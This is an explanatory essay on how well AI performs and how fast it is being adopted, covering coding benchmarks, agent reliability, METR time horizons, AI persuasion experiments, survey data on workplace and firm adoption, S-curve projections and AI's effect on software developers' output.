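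Coding benchmarks can overstate or understate how well AI works. SWE-bench gives models real problems from open-source software and checks their solutions with automated tests. According to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), a brief news summary, human maintainers rejected half of the solutions that passed, because the code was poor or broke the project's conventions. But when OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed in one version of the benchmark, it found that at least 59.4% had tests that rejected correct solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*.

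A benchmark also can't distinguish between the best models once they get nearly everything right. Epoch AI declared the hardest tier of FrontierMath saturated in this sense after Astra's result, 14 months after the tier launched, when the best score was about 5%. Narayanan and Kapoor compare the field to mountaineers who keep reaching false summits. Bengio and colleagues add that developers sometimes optimise models for benchmarks in ways that don't carry over smoothly to real use. Still, a rise from about 5% to 97.6% is a real gain in ability, and if sceptics dismiss every benchmark that models beat, soon no evidence will be able to change their minds.

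### How small errors add up

Narayanan and Kapoor use the term "capability-reliability gap" for the difference between what a system can do and what it does dependably. The gap matters most in long tasks. Suppose an AI agent, a system that carries out a task over many steps, needs 20 steps to prepare a tax return. If it gets each step right with probability *r*, its errors are independent and nobody corrects them, the return will be faultless with probability *r*²⁰.

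| Reliability per step | Faultless returns if nobody corrects errors | Faultless returns if someone catches and fixes half the errors |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 60% |
| 99% | 82% | 90% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 99% |

At 99% per step, which sounds excellent, nearly one client in five would get a return with a mistake in it.

Real errors rarely meet both conditions. Coding agents run their programs and fix many of their mistakes, which is one reason they have advanced so far. Errors also tend to cluster. If the agent misreads one client's instructions, it may get most of that client's return wrong without affecting the others, so more returns are free of errors than the table suggests. The calculation is most useful as a reason to ask who will catch the errors and how much of the time AI saves will be spent looking for them.

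Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured the gap directly in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. Narayanan is a co-author, so the work comes from the normalcy camp. The team tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on 165 general-assistant tasks, such as searching the web and handling files, and on 26 airline customer-service tasks. They ran each task five times, reworded the instructions in five ways and deliberately made some of the agents' tools fail.

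One of their measures is consistency. An agent that succeeds in a share *p* of its attempts at a task scores (2*p* − 1)² for that task, so it scores 1 if it always succeeds or always fails and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Two bookkeeping agents that each get 60% of jobs right have the same accuracy but can differ widely in consistency. If one always succeeds at the same 60% of jobs and always fails at the rest, it scores 1, and the office can give it the jobs it is good at. If the other succeeds in 60% of its attempts at every job, it scores 0.04, and someone has to check everything it does.

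Over two years of releases, the models became much more accurate, but their overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on the customer-service tasks and slight gains on the others. Rewording a request without changing its meaning could still make an agent fail. Newer models' stated confidence came closer to their actual success rate, but on the assistant tasks they weren't noticeably better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they can find more ways to tackle a problem.

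Rabanser and colleagues reasonably left safety out of the overall score because an average can hide rare disasters. But the newest models broke far fewer rules than older ones, so the score understates progress. It also penalises an agent for reaching the right answer by a different route each time, which matters more in auditing than in copywriting. The team used only two benchmarks and ran the agents with one setup on each. The results are stronger evidence that agents still fail unpredictably than that reliability has stopped improving.

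This matters less when someone reviews the work. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably can be a good assistant to an accountant who reads everything before it goes out, but the accountant couldn't let it file returns on its own. The team thinks such review explains why so many programmers adopted coding assistants despite the tools' errors.

### METR's time horizons

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures how long a task AI can complete. It pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs AI agents on the same tasks and fits a curve to the results. In a simple form, the probability of success on a task that takes a person time *t* is 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*), where *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The AI model's 50% time horizon is *h*,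 the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. Its 80% horizon is the shorter length at which the curve predicts success 80% of the time.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, put the 50% horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes and found that the best models' horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Growth looked faster by 2026. METR (2026) calculated in January that horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024, and in May it estimated the horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Mythos at 16 hours or more.

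METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures the difficulty of a task, and that agents usually finish much faster than people. A 16-hour horizon doesn't mean that AI can work unsupervised for 16 hours, or do two days of an accountant's job. The people METR timed were new to each task, like freelancers on their first day. Someone who already knew the project would be quicker, so a task that takes them two hours might be much harder for AI than a two-hour task in METR's set. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. Its *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) looked at self-driving and computer use, and found similar exponential trends at different levels.

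A 50% success rate is also far too low for most work. If an agent were equally likely to fail in every minute of a task, a 50% horizon of 12 hours would imply an 80% horizon of just under four hours and a 99% horizon of about ten minutes. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, and very short ones. Its data suggest that failures are more concentrated in particular tasks than this calculation assumes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. This pattern helps employers who can identify which tasks the agent reliably completes.

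In 2026, models began to exceed what METR's tasks could reliably measure. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, noted that METR's estimate of a 12-hour time horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks, which left too few failures to set an upper limit. METR now warns that it can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with those tasks. The estimates also depend on which tasks are used. GPT-5's horizon rose from 2 hours 17 minutes to more than three and a half hours between one version of the task set and the next, although METR says most of its new estimates fell within the old margins of error.

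Two independent reanalyses suggest that the trend is more reliable than the individual estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) accounted for uncertainty in the human times, which METR had treated as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could plausibly make the horizons too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) examined 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If anything, this makes the recent progress more impressive than the earlier progress.

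### From test tasks to real work

METR also ran a randomised trial in 2025 to test whether AI helps people do their own jobs. AI tools slowed experienced software developers by 19%, according to *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains*. The trial used models from early 2025, when the best time horizons were under two hours, but people still cite it as proof that coding tools don't work. An AI that is new to a project also helps experienced developers least. The trial is better evidence that a model can do well on coding benchmarks and still slow a good programmer down than it is of what today's agents can do.

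OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents completed real research tasks on their own. Between March and October 2026, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Success also varied widely by kind of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring the training of a model, 35% at launching it, and 25% at writing the code that runs finished models for users.

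Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from these data, and from similar data at Google, that METR's chart badly overstates what AI can do in practice. He seems to be right about AI's current ability. OpenAI's figures imply a 50% horizon of perhaps two or three hours on real research, against 16 hours or more in METR's tests. Some of that gap could come from the choice of tasks, and OpenAI's success rates are its own estimates. Naam also thinks the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. But success on the longer tasks rose more than two and a half times in seven months. The figures give some support to normalcy forecasts because they are low, and to hype forecasts because they are rising fast.

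METR's tasks differ from real work partly because a computer has to be able to score them. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's measurements. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, says METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Progress on checkable tasks remained exponential, but models did worse where the work called for judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

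The likely cause is reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for success. It works well when a computer can check each answer, as in mathematics and coding, but is much harder to apply when success is vague or takes months to show. The same limit affects evidence for recursive self-improvement (RSI). METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. But 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* notes that this estimate applies to tasks that are easy to measure. Anthropic also redacted most of METR's reasoning about how much of the speed-up came from AI.

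An accountant would probably find the distinction between checkable and judgement tasks more useful than any single horizon. Software can check whether a ledger balances or whether the figures on a return match the receipts. It is much harder to check whether a client's unusual deduction would be upheld if the tax authority disputed it, and it may be years before anyone finds out.

### Persuasion and political forecasting

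Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that trials in real settings usually show modest gains for professionals, with AI helping them more than replacing them. They think people are already close to the best possible performance in some fields, because chance decides much of the outcome. They therefore predicted that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially if the humans work in teams with simple automated tools. They predicted the same for persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

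*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) has since reported the most demanding test of AI persuasion. Its four experiments randomly assigned 6,923 people to a text conversation with an AI system, a human persuader or, as a control, a chatbot discussing something neutral. In three experiments, people rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had helped choose the topics, had done about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000.

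The debaters moved opinion 8.3 points more than the control conversation did, and the AI moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters. The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters eight hours with a coaching tool that showed what the AI would have written at each point in their earlier conversations. The coached debaters still trailed the AI by 4.1 points, and no individual human in these experiments clearly outperformed it.

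When the researchers limited AI to roughly the debaters' pace and length, it lost its advantage and was only as persuasive as the coached debaters. Without those limits, it answered in under a second with about 294 words, while a debater took 95 seconds to write 54. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted most of the difference in persuasion, and AI made about 37 per conversation without the limits but only 12 with them.

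In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI increased donations by 21 pence per person compared with the control. Professional canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased donations by less than 7 pence.

These results refute the idea that trained people are close to the limit of persuasion in text. They also weaken the reasoning behind the prediction. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued that speed gives machines a decisive edge in only a few real-world tasks, but writing persuasive messages turns out to be a task where it does.

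The experiments don't refute the prediction, because nobody in them had to act seriously against their own interest. In an earlier test, people could give up a £20 bonus, and Narayanan and Kapoor objected that people often give to charity willingly. That objection applies even more to £1, and agreeing with a policy proposal requires no sacrifice. A real test would measure whether AI is better than a skilled fraudster at getting someone to hand over her savings, and no ethics committee would approve it. The human debaters also had less help than the prediction allows. The platform blocked pasting, so they couldn't use prepared answers, and a team with a searchable file of facts might have narrowed the gap.

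The effects were also weaker months later. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again after five to ten months, AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to give. The participants were paid volunteers who typically spent 14 minutes on a policy conversation, and few voters would give a campaign's chatbot that much time.

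Although the study shows AI working extremely well at its task, one finding supports Bender and Hanna. People could hardly tell when their partner was giving them false information. The share of inaccurate claims barely correlated (0.05) with people's sense that the partner had lied or made things up, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones. A system can therefore work very well for a campaign but badly for the voters it misinforms.

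The forecasting prediction is harder to test than it looks. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, objected that evolution never selected people for making the best possible forecasts, so there is no reason to think they have reached the limit. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that they were describing people with tools, training and data, not the unaided brain. They think extra calculation soon stops helping in forecasting, unlike in chess. A trained team with fairly simple software, they argue, can already extract nearly everything the evidence contains, and better polls would help both people and AI.

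To refute this prediction in a forecasting tournament, an AI system would have to beat a trained team with simple tools, on many geopolitical questions, by more than luck could explain. Beating the average entrant, or even the best individual, would not be enough. Forecasters often measure accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and what happened, counted as 1 or 0. Someone who gives an event a 70% chance scores 0.09 if it happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, and lower is better.

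Even then, the result would be open to dispute, because the guide also counts advances in AI as improvements to human ability. If the human team may consult the same AI system, it can lose badly only by ignoring good advice. The prediction is meaningful only if "simple automated tools" excludes the system being tested. The prediction may also set too high a standard for practical purposes. An AI that only matched a good team could answer thousands of questions a day for a few pounds, and most governments and firms have no such team.

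## How fast is AI being adopted?

In May 2026, 62% of working-age American adults were using generative AI, according to the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026). At about the same time, workers were using it for 6.3% of working hours, according to The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* Both numbers come from the Real-Time Population Survey, in which the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming question about 5,000 people every quarter. AI can therefore seem to be spreading at record speed or to have hardly started, depending on whether one counts users or working hours.

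### Counting people and counting firms

Measured AI adoption depends heavily on how often someone has to use AI to count as a user. In a February 2026 Gallup survey of 23,717 American employees, half used AI in their job at least a few times a year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Half of all US employees now use artificial intelligence at work*. The Common Sense's *Half Of US Workers Now Use AI At Work* (2026) adds that 28% used it at least a few times a week and 13% used it daily. About three quarters of the employees who use AI at work therefore don't use it every day.

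The US Census Bureau surveys businesses instead, asking every fortnight whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. In November 2025 it broadened the question from AI used "in producing goods or services" to AI used in any business function. Under the old wording, a bakery that only used a chatbot to write its adverts would have answered no. The Economic Innovation Group gives a rate of 10% on the old question in September 2025 and 17.3% on the new one in November. Joining the two series would make adoption appear to rise by nearly three quarters in two months, so Poleg charts them separately in *Firms using AI*. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note by Allen (2026), compares five industries and finds that the jump was 159% in manufacturing but only 47% in professional services. The difference would make sense if many manufacturers were using AI in the office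 but not on the production line.

On the new question, about 18% of firms were using AI at the end of 2025. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts the rate at 19.8% by early May 2026, and Tran's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) puts it at 22% by the end of July. Firms roughly predicted this growth. According to a government paper described by TechInformed, over 20% of firms expected at the end of 2025 to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were. Firms had been too optimistic in 2023, when they expected the share to grow by more than a quarter and it grew by 14%.

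The old question produced at least one false alarm. In November 2025, Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* argued that business adoption was flatlining because the share of Americans using AI at work, estimated from the Census data, had fallen one percentage point to 11%. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026), the share of workers who said they used generative AI for their jobs rose from 37.4% to 40.7% that same quarter, the largest quarterly rise in the data. A one-point dip was weak evidence of a stall, especially since the Census question missed much of how people use AI in offices.

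According to Allen, firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9% of American firms but employ 56% of the workers. They are also the most likely to use AI. In the Census survey, 37% of them used it, compared with under 20% of firms with four or fewer employees. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), which uses an extra set of Census questions, found that 18% of firms used AI, or 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees.

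The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta also weights its survey of executives by employment, and its figure for November 2025 was 78%. Allen thinks this is so far above the Census Bureau's 18% probably mainly because the surveys differ in sampling and in what they count. Weighting the Census figure by employment raises it only to 32%, which explains about a quarter of the gap. The rest presumably comes from differences in the questions and in who answers them. About one in ten people who fill in the Census form say they don't know whether their firm uses AI, and Allen suggests that senior executives may feel pressure to say yes.

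Executives report similar levels of adoption in other rich countries. @IT's *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (2026) summarises a study of about 6,000 executives, which found that 78% of firms used AI in the United States, 71% in Britain, 65% in Germany and 59% in Australia. The executives themselves used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and 28% never used it. These figures cannot be generalised to China, or to poorer countries where far fewer people work in offices.

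The highest figures tend to come from unusual samples. Goldman Sachs surveyed 2,473 alumni of its programme for small businesses in August 2026, and 86% used AI, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026). Owners who join such a programme are probably keener on new tools than most small business owners. Even among these firms, only 15% had fully integrated AI into their core operations.

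### How much working time involves AI

Narayanan and Kapoor's figure of 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours comes from the first version of Bick, Blandin and Deming's survey, which The Harvard Crimson (2024) covered. To estimate the hours, the economists asked people how many days in the past week they had used AI for work, and how long they had used it on those days. A revised version, *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024), combines the surveys from August and November 2024. It found that 26% of workers used generative AI for their job, but only 9% used it every working day. On days when they used it, 21% of users spent under 15 minutes with it, 47% spent 15 to 59 minutes, and 32% spent an hour or more.

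Respondents reported their time using AI in bands, which is presumably why the estimates are ranges. For example, someone who works 40 hours a week and uses AI for 15 to 59 minutes on each of three days spends between 45 minutes and nearly three hours using it, or 2% to 7% of her working hours. Three quarters of workers didn't use AI for their jobs, so the average across all workers was much lower than the average among users.

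The economists have since raised their estimates for 2024. The February 2025 revision gave AI's share of work hours as 1% to 5%. The journal version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, published in 2026, gives 1% to 7%, and raises its estimate of the share of adults using AI in late 2024 from 39% to 45%. In the economists' current series, AI's share of work hours has grown by about half, from 4.1% in the third quarter of 2024 to 6.3% in the latest figure. Many people still quote the original range, and comparing its midpoint, 2%, with the latest figure would wrongly suggest that the share has tripled in two years.

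Most of that growth came from new users. Over the same period, the share of workers who had used AI for their job in the past week rose by 39%, from 28.2% to 39.2%, while AI-assisted hours rose by 54%. If users and non-users work similar hours, the share of working time the average weekly user spent using AI rose from 14.5% to 16%. As the FRED Blog notes, existing users are relying on AI more, but only by about a tenth. In an accounting office of twenty people with average habits, about eight would use AI in a given week, for a little over six hours each.

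### Which tasks people use it for

Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 14,000 workers between August 2025 and May 2026 for *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*. Workers gave their occupation and were shown its ten most important tasks from a government database, because asking about each of the thousands of tasks in the economy would take far too long. They ticked the tasks they did, and then the ones for which they regularly used AI.

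The team calls this pattern "widespread but shallow". In more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI. But fewer than 3% of tasks have a majority of workers using AI, and the share doesn't exceed 70% for any task. Even in occupations where nearly everyone uses AI, people use it for different parts of the job. Two accountants might both count as users, for example, when one drafts client letters with it and the other only looks up tax rules.

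A job's tasks predict AI adoption only moderately well. Researchers' scores of how much of an occupation's work AI could in principle affect explain between 5% and 53% of the variation in use, depending on the score. The scores predicted that 61% of medical secretaries would use AI, but only 16.8% do. Bick and colleagues suspect that privacy rules and limited technical skills hold such workers back. Among laundry and dry-cleaning workers, 49% use AI, about twice the share that common scores predicted. Workers who choose how to do their work often seem to find unexpected uses for it.

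AI companies also publish task figures based on what people type into their chatbots, but these are hard to interpret. More than 15% of ChatGPT conversations in OpenAI's data fall under "Edit written materials or documents", although only 2.4% of workers are in occupations that list this as a task. If an accountant asks ChatGPT to tidy up a letter to the tax authority, the software that sorts the conversations classifies the request as editing rather than tax work. The data from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft also correlate only weakly with one another, at below 0.4.

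People who already use AI will probably come to use it for more tasks. Workers who have used it for at least six months use it for more of their tasks than newer users do, which suggests that people learn it on one task and then try it on others. The same pattern could appear without any learning if enthusiasts start earlier and use AI more. Bick and colleagues have some evidence against that explanation, since people whose work makes them likely to adopt AI are also more likely to use it at home. This evidence fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that users need time to find out what a product is good for.

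The table gives the latest American figure for each way of counting.

| What is counted | Share | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults who use generative AI at all | 62% | May 2026 | Washington Center for Equitable Growth |
| Workers who use it for their job | 45% | May 2026 | Washington Center for Equitable Growth |
| Workers who used it for their job in the past week | 39% | Second quarter of 2026 | The FRED Blog |
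| Employees who use AI at work every day | 13% | February 2026 | The Common Sense |
| Firms that use AI, each counted once | 22% | July 2026 | Tran |
| Firms that use AI, weighted by employment (Census) | 32% | November 2025 to January 2026 | *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* |
| Firms that use AI, weighted by employment (executives) | 78% | November 2025 | Allen |
| Work hours assisted by generative AI | 6.3% | Second quarter of 2026 | The FRED Blog |
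| Tasks for which most workers use it | Under 3% | August 2025 to May 2026 | Washington Center for Equitable Growth |

A firm can adopt AI without most of its staff using it. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that 57% of firms using AI used it in three or fewer business functions. Human Progress quotes a regional survey in which the share of service firms using AI rose from 40% in 2025 to more than 60% in 2026, but a small share of the workers in those firms accounted for most of the use.

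### Spending, and work that nobody watches

Surveys of working time probably miss much of what AI agents do on their own. If an accountant spends five minutes telling an agent to reconcile a year of receipts overnight, a survey would record only five minutes of AI use. Few people work like this yet. MH&L News' *Half of Small Business Workers Use AI* reports that only 6% of the AI users in a 2026 survey of small-business workers automated whole workflows with minimal human involvement. But as more people do, the share of working hours spent using AI will become a worse measure of how much work AI does.

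Revenue reflects some of this, because heavy users generally pay more. Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's annualised revenue was close to $70 billion. If that is right, it has more than tripled from $20 billion in 2025, while the share of American workers using AI rose by only a few percentage points. Some of the money comes from other countries and from people's private use, but the contrast suggests that a minority of customers are buying much more than before. Allen raises the possibility that demand from a few fields, such as software engineering, could be enough to justify the industry's investment. But revenue also depends on prices, and firms can pay for AI subscriptions that their staff don't use.

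### Comparisons with computers and other apps

In 1984, three years after IBM launched its personal computer (PC), 25% of American workers used a computer for their job. In 2024, two years after the launch of ChatGPT, 27% used generative AI for theirs. Bick and colleagues copied the wording of the government's 1984 question so that the two figures could be compared. They concluded that AI was spreading about as fast as the PC had at work, and faster outside it. After revising their 2024 figures, they now think AI has spread faster at work too. Early users of both technologies tended to be younger, better educated and better paid than average. But women were more likely than men to use computers, largely because so many of them were secretaries, while men have been more likely to use AI.

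In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor object that comparing AI adoption with PC adoption ignores how many hours people spend on each, and that a PC was expensive while a chatbot costs little or nothing. They think AI adoption may have been much slower than PC adoption, depending on how it is measured.

Bick and colleagues suggest low cost as one reason AI may have spread faster. That doesn't invalidate the comparison, but it does mean that becoming a user takes less commitment. An employer who bought a PC in 1984 had usually decided what it was for, whereas anyone can try ChatGPT briefly and then forget about it.

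The point about hours is stronger, but these data can't settle it because the 1984 question only allowed a yes or no. A typist might have used a word processor all day, so AI could well have been level with computers in users but behind in hours. On the other hand, the question asked about "a computer", which would have included terminals connected to an office mainframe. Some of the 25% weren't using PCs, so PC adoption must have started more slowly than that figure suggests.

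The widely shared chart showing that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months is worse evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor's complaints about the comparisons with Instagram and Netflix are fair, and *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* adds that Spotify, another app on the chart, was invitation-only at first. User numbers in the first two months of a much-discussed app mostly reflect curiosity. Threads and Pokémon Go grew at least as fast as ChatGPT, and Threads turned out to be "something of a dud". ChatGPT itself apparently took another year to reach 200 million users.

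But use of ChatGPT didn't fall off after its launch as use of Threads did. By December 2024 OpenAI was reporting over 300 million weekly users, though the earlier counts may define a user differently. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026) also shows that the share of American adults using any generative AI has risen every quarter since the series began, from 44.6% in the third quarter of 2024 to 61.8% in the second quarter of 2026. If most people had tried chatbots out of curiosity and then given up, that share should have fallen at some point. People who took the chart to mean that chatbots would become a common personal tool within a few years were right. But the chart wasn't evidence that workplaces would change as fast, because two months is too short for a firm to reorganise.

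Narayanan and Kapoor also have a plausible explanation for why AI feels faster than earlier technologies, even to people who rarely use it. In the 1990s, someone who heard about the internet might wait years for a PC to become affordable, and practice in the meantime at work or at a friend's house. New AI features reach people's phones the day they are released. People have to keep deciding whether to use them, and keep hearing that they will fall behind if they don't.

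### What an S-curve implies

New technologies often spread along an S-shaped curve. Few people use them at first, then growth speeds up as users show others what to do, and finally it slows because most people who want the technology already have it. The standard formula is

a(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

Here *a*(*t*) is the share using the technology at time *t*, *K* is the ceiling that share approaches, *t*₀ is the time it reaches half that ceiling, and *r* is the speed. Rearranging the formula gives ln(*a*/(*K* − *a*)) = *r*(*t* − *t*₀), which is a straight line in *t* with slope *r*. Two readings are therefore enough to calculate the speed for an assumed ceiling.

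The Census figures rose from about 18% of firms to 22% in eight months, or 0.67 of a year. If every firm will eventually use AI, so that *K* is 100%, then *r* is the rise from ln(0.18/0.82) = −1.52 to ln(0.22/0.78) = −1.27, divided by 0.67, which is about 0.38 a year. At that rate, half of firms would be using AI by the end of 2029, about 3.4 years after July 2026. Going from 10% to 90% would take 2 ln 9/*r*, or about 12 years.

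Other ceilings give very different answers.

| Assumed ceiling | Speed (*r*, per year) | Date at half the ceiling | Time from 10% to 90% of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of firms | 0.38 | End of 2029 | 12 years |
| 50% of firms | 0.50 | Early 2027 | 9 years |
| 30% of firms | 0.91 | Mid-2025 | 5 years |

All of these curves pass exactly through both readings, so we can't tell from two readings which ceiling is right. If the ceiling is 100%, most of the growth in adoption among firms is still to come, but if it is 30%, most of that growth has already happened.

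A ceiling of 30% on adoption is probably too low. Garcia Luna (2026), in *AI adoption in business grows steadily but unevenly*, reports that most firms without AI say it doesn't apply to what they do. That suggests a low ceiling, particularly since 57% of American firms have fewer than five employees. But these firms may simply not have found a use for AI yet. A laundry owner might well have said it didn't apply, and about half of laundry workers now use it.

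If the readings of 18% and 22% are rounded to the nearest whole number, the 12-year estimate could be anything from 9 to 16 years. Mixing the two Census questions causes a much larger error. A curve through 10% from the old question in September 2025 and 22% from the new question in July 2026 would show adoption among firms rising from 10% to 90% in only about four years.

The figures for workers are better suited to this exercise because there are eight, all on the same question. A line fitted to all eight, again with a ceiling of 100%, gives an *r* of 0.35 and about 13 years from 10% to 90%, close to the result for firms. By that estimate, half of workers will be using generative AI for their jobs by about the end of 2026. The result still depends on which readings are used. The first and last readings alone give 15 years, but starting one quarter later, after a dip in late 2024, gives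 11.

These curves don't measure how heavily AI is used, so a firm that uses it once a fortnight counts as much as one that has reorganized around it. The share of work hours that involve AI rose from 4.1% to 6.3% in about 21 months, and applying the same formula to it gives an *r* of only 0.26. At that rate, half of all work hours would involve AI in about 2036, and going from 10% to 90% of the ceiling would take 17 years. A ceiling of 100% is clearly too high for hours, because many people do physical work such as driving trucks or drawing blood, but lowering it to 50% only shortens the 17 years to 16.

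On the hours curve with a ceiling of 100%, AI would take about 11 years to go from 5% to 50%. Electric motors, Narayanan and Kapoor's favourite precedent, took roughly two decades to do the same in American factories. If *r* stays constant, the data suggest that AI will spread somewhat faster than electric motors did, but much more slowly than Suleyman's forecast of 12 to 18 months for most professional tasks. If Patel is right that firms are mainly waiting for models that can learn on the job, *r* would jump when such models arrived, and earlier adoption figures would not help predict the jump.

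## What has adoption done to productivity and jobs so far?

Software developers provide the best evidence on how AI affects productivity, because they adopted it early and their tools record almost everything they produce. AI has greatly increased the amount of code they write, but much less of that gain has reached the people who use software.

### From more code to more software

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. A pull request is a batch of code changes that colleagues normally review before merging it into the main program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 of the company's developers. The average active developer submitted 21.2 a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, so the company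 met its target two months early.

AI may not have caused all of that increase. To estimate its share, the researchers compared the change in each developer's output after they started using AI with the change for colleagues whose AI use stayed the same in those months. Their main estimate is that AI, at the level of use in April 2026, made developers 1.46 times as productive, measured by pull requests. Output rose by about 12% when someone started using AI, and most of the remaining gain came with further use. Two other methods, which compare adopters only with people who hadn't adopted yet, gave average gains of 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. The researchers think these methods understate a gain that grows over time.

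The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, which suggests that developers did not meet the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. But nobody measured the value of the extra code. The company was also close to a best case, since it put no limit on what developers could spend on AI. Adoption raised output by 44% in code projects started since 2022. In older projects, the estimated increase was only 12%, too small to distinguish from no effect. Firms that depend on old software will probably gain less.

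The extra code also needed reviewing. The company's number of pull requests roughly tripled while its number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%. Developers didn't later reverse a larger share of changes, which is some evidence that quality held up, but this measure misses working code that will be hard to maintain in a few years.

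Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured the gains at stages closer to the customer. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier, because many apparent non-users today may be using AI privately. The table shows their estimates for developers who adopted all three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the programmer and agents that work alone.

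| Measure of output | Multiple of output without AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (finished versions for users) | 1.3 |

Demirer and colleagues explain the decline with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output at one stage and human effort at the next. This elasticity measures how easily one input can replace another, and 0.25 is low. If the two inputs have equal weight, a standard production formula gives

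Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

Here *Y* is finished work, *X* is code and *H* is human effort, and all three start at 1. Doubling the code while human effort stays the same raises finished work by 21%. Unlimited code raises it by only 26%. (The equal weights are only for illustration.)

That limit applies only while people have to do the later stages. The company in the first study partly avoided it by letting AI review code. An accounting firm would find this harder, because AI can check a colleague's figures but can't legally sign the audit.

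Demirer and colleagues also looked at four large marketplaces for apps. Developers have been releasing more new apps since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in the three months after release hasn't increased in any of the four. The extra apps may be poor, or people may not have found them yet. Some of the gain could also be in software that companies build for themselves, which app marketplaces don't include. In a 2026 survey by the consulting firm McKinsey, 32% of respondents said their organisation had decided against buying some software because it could build its own with coding agents.

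### From individual gains to earnings and pay

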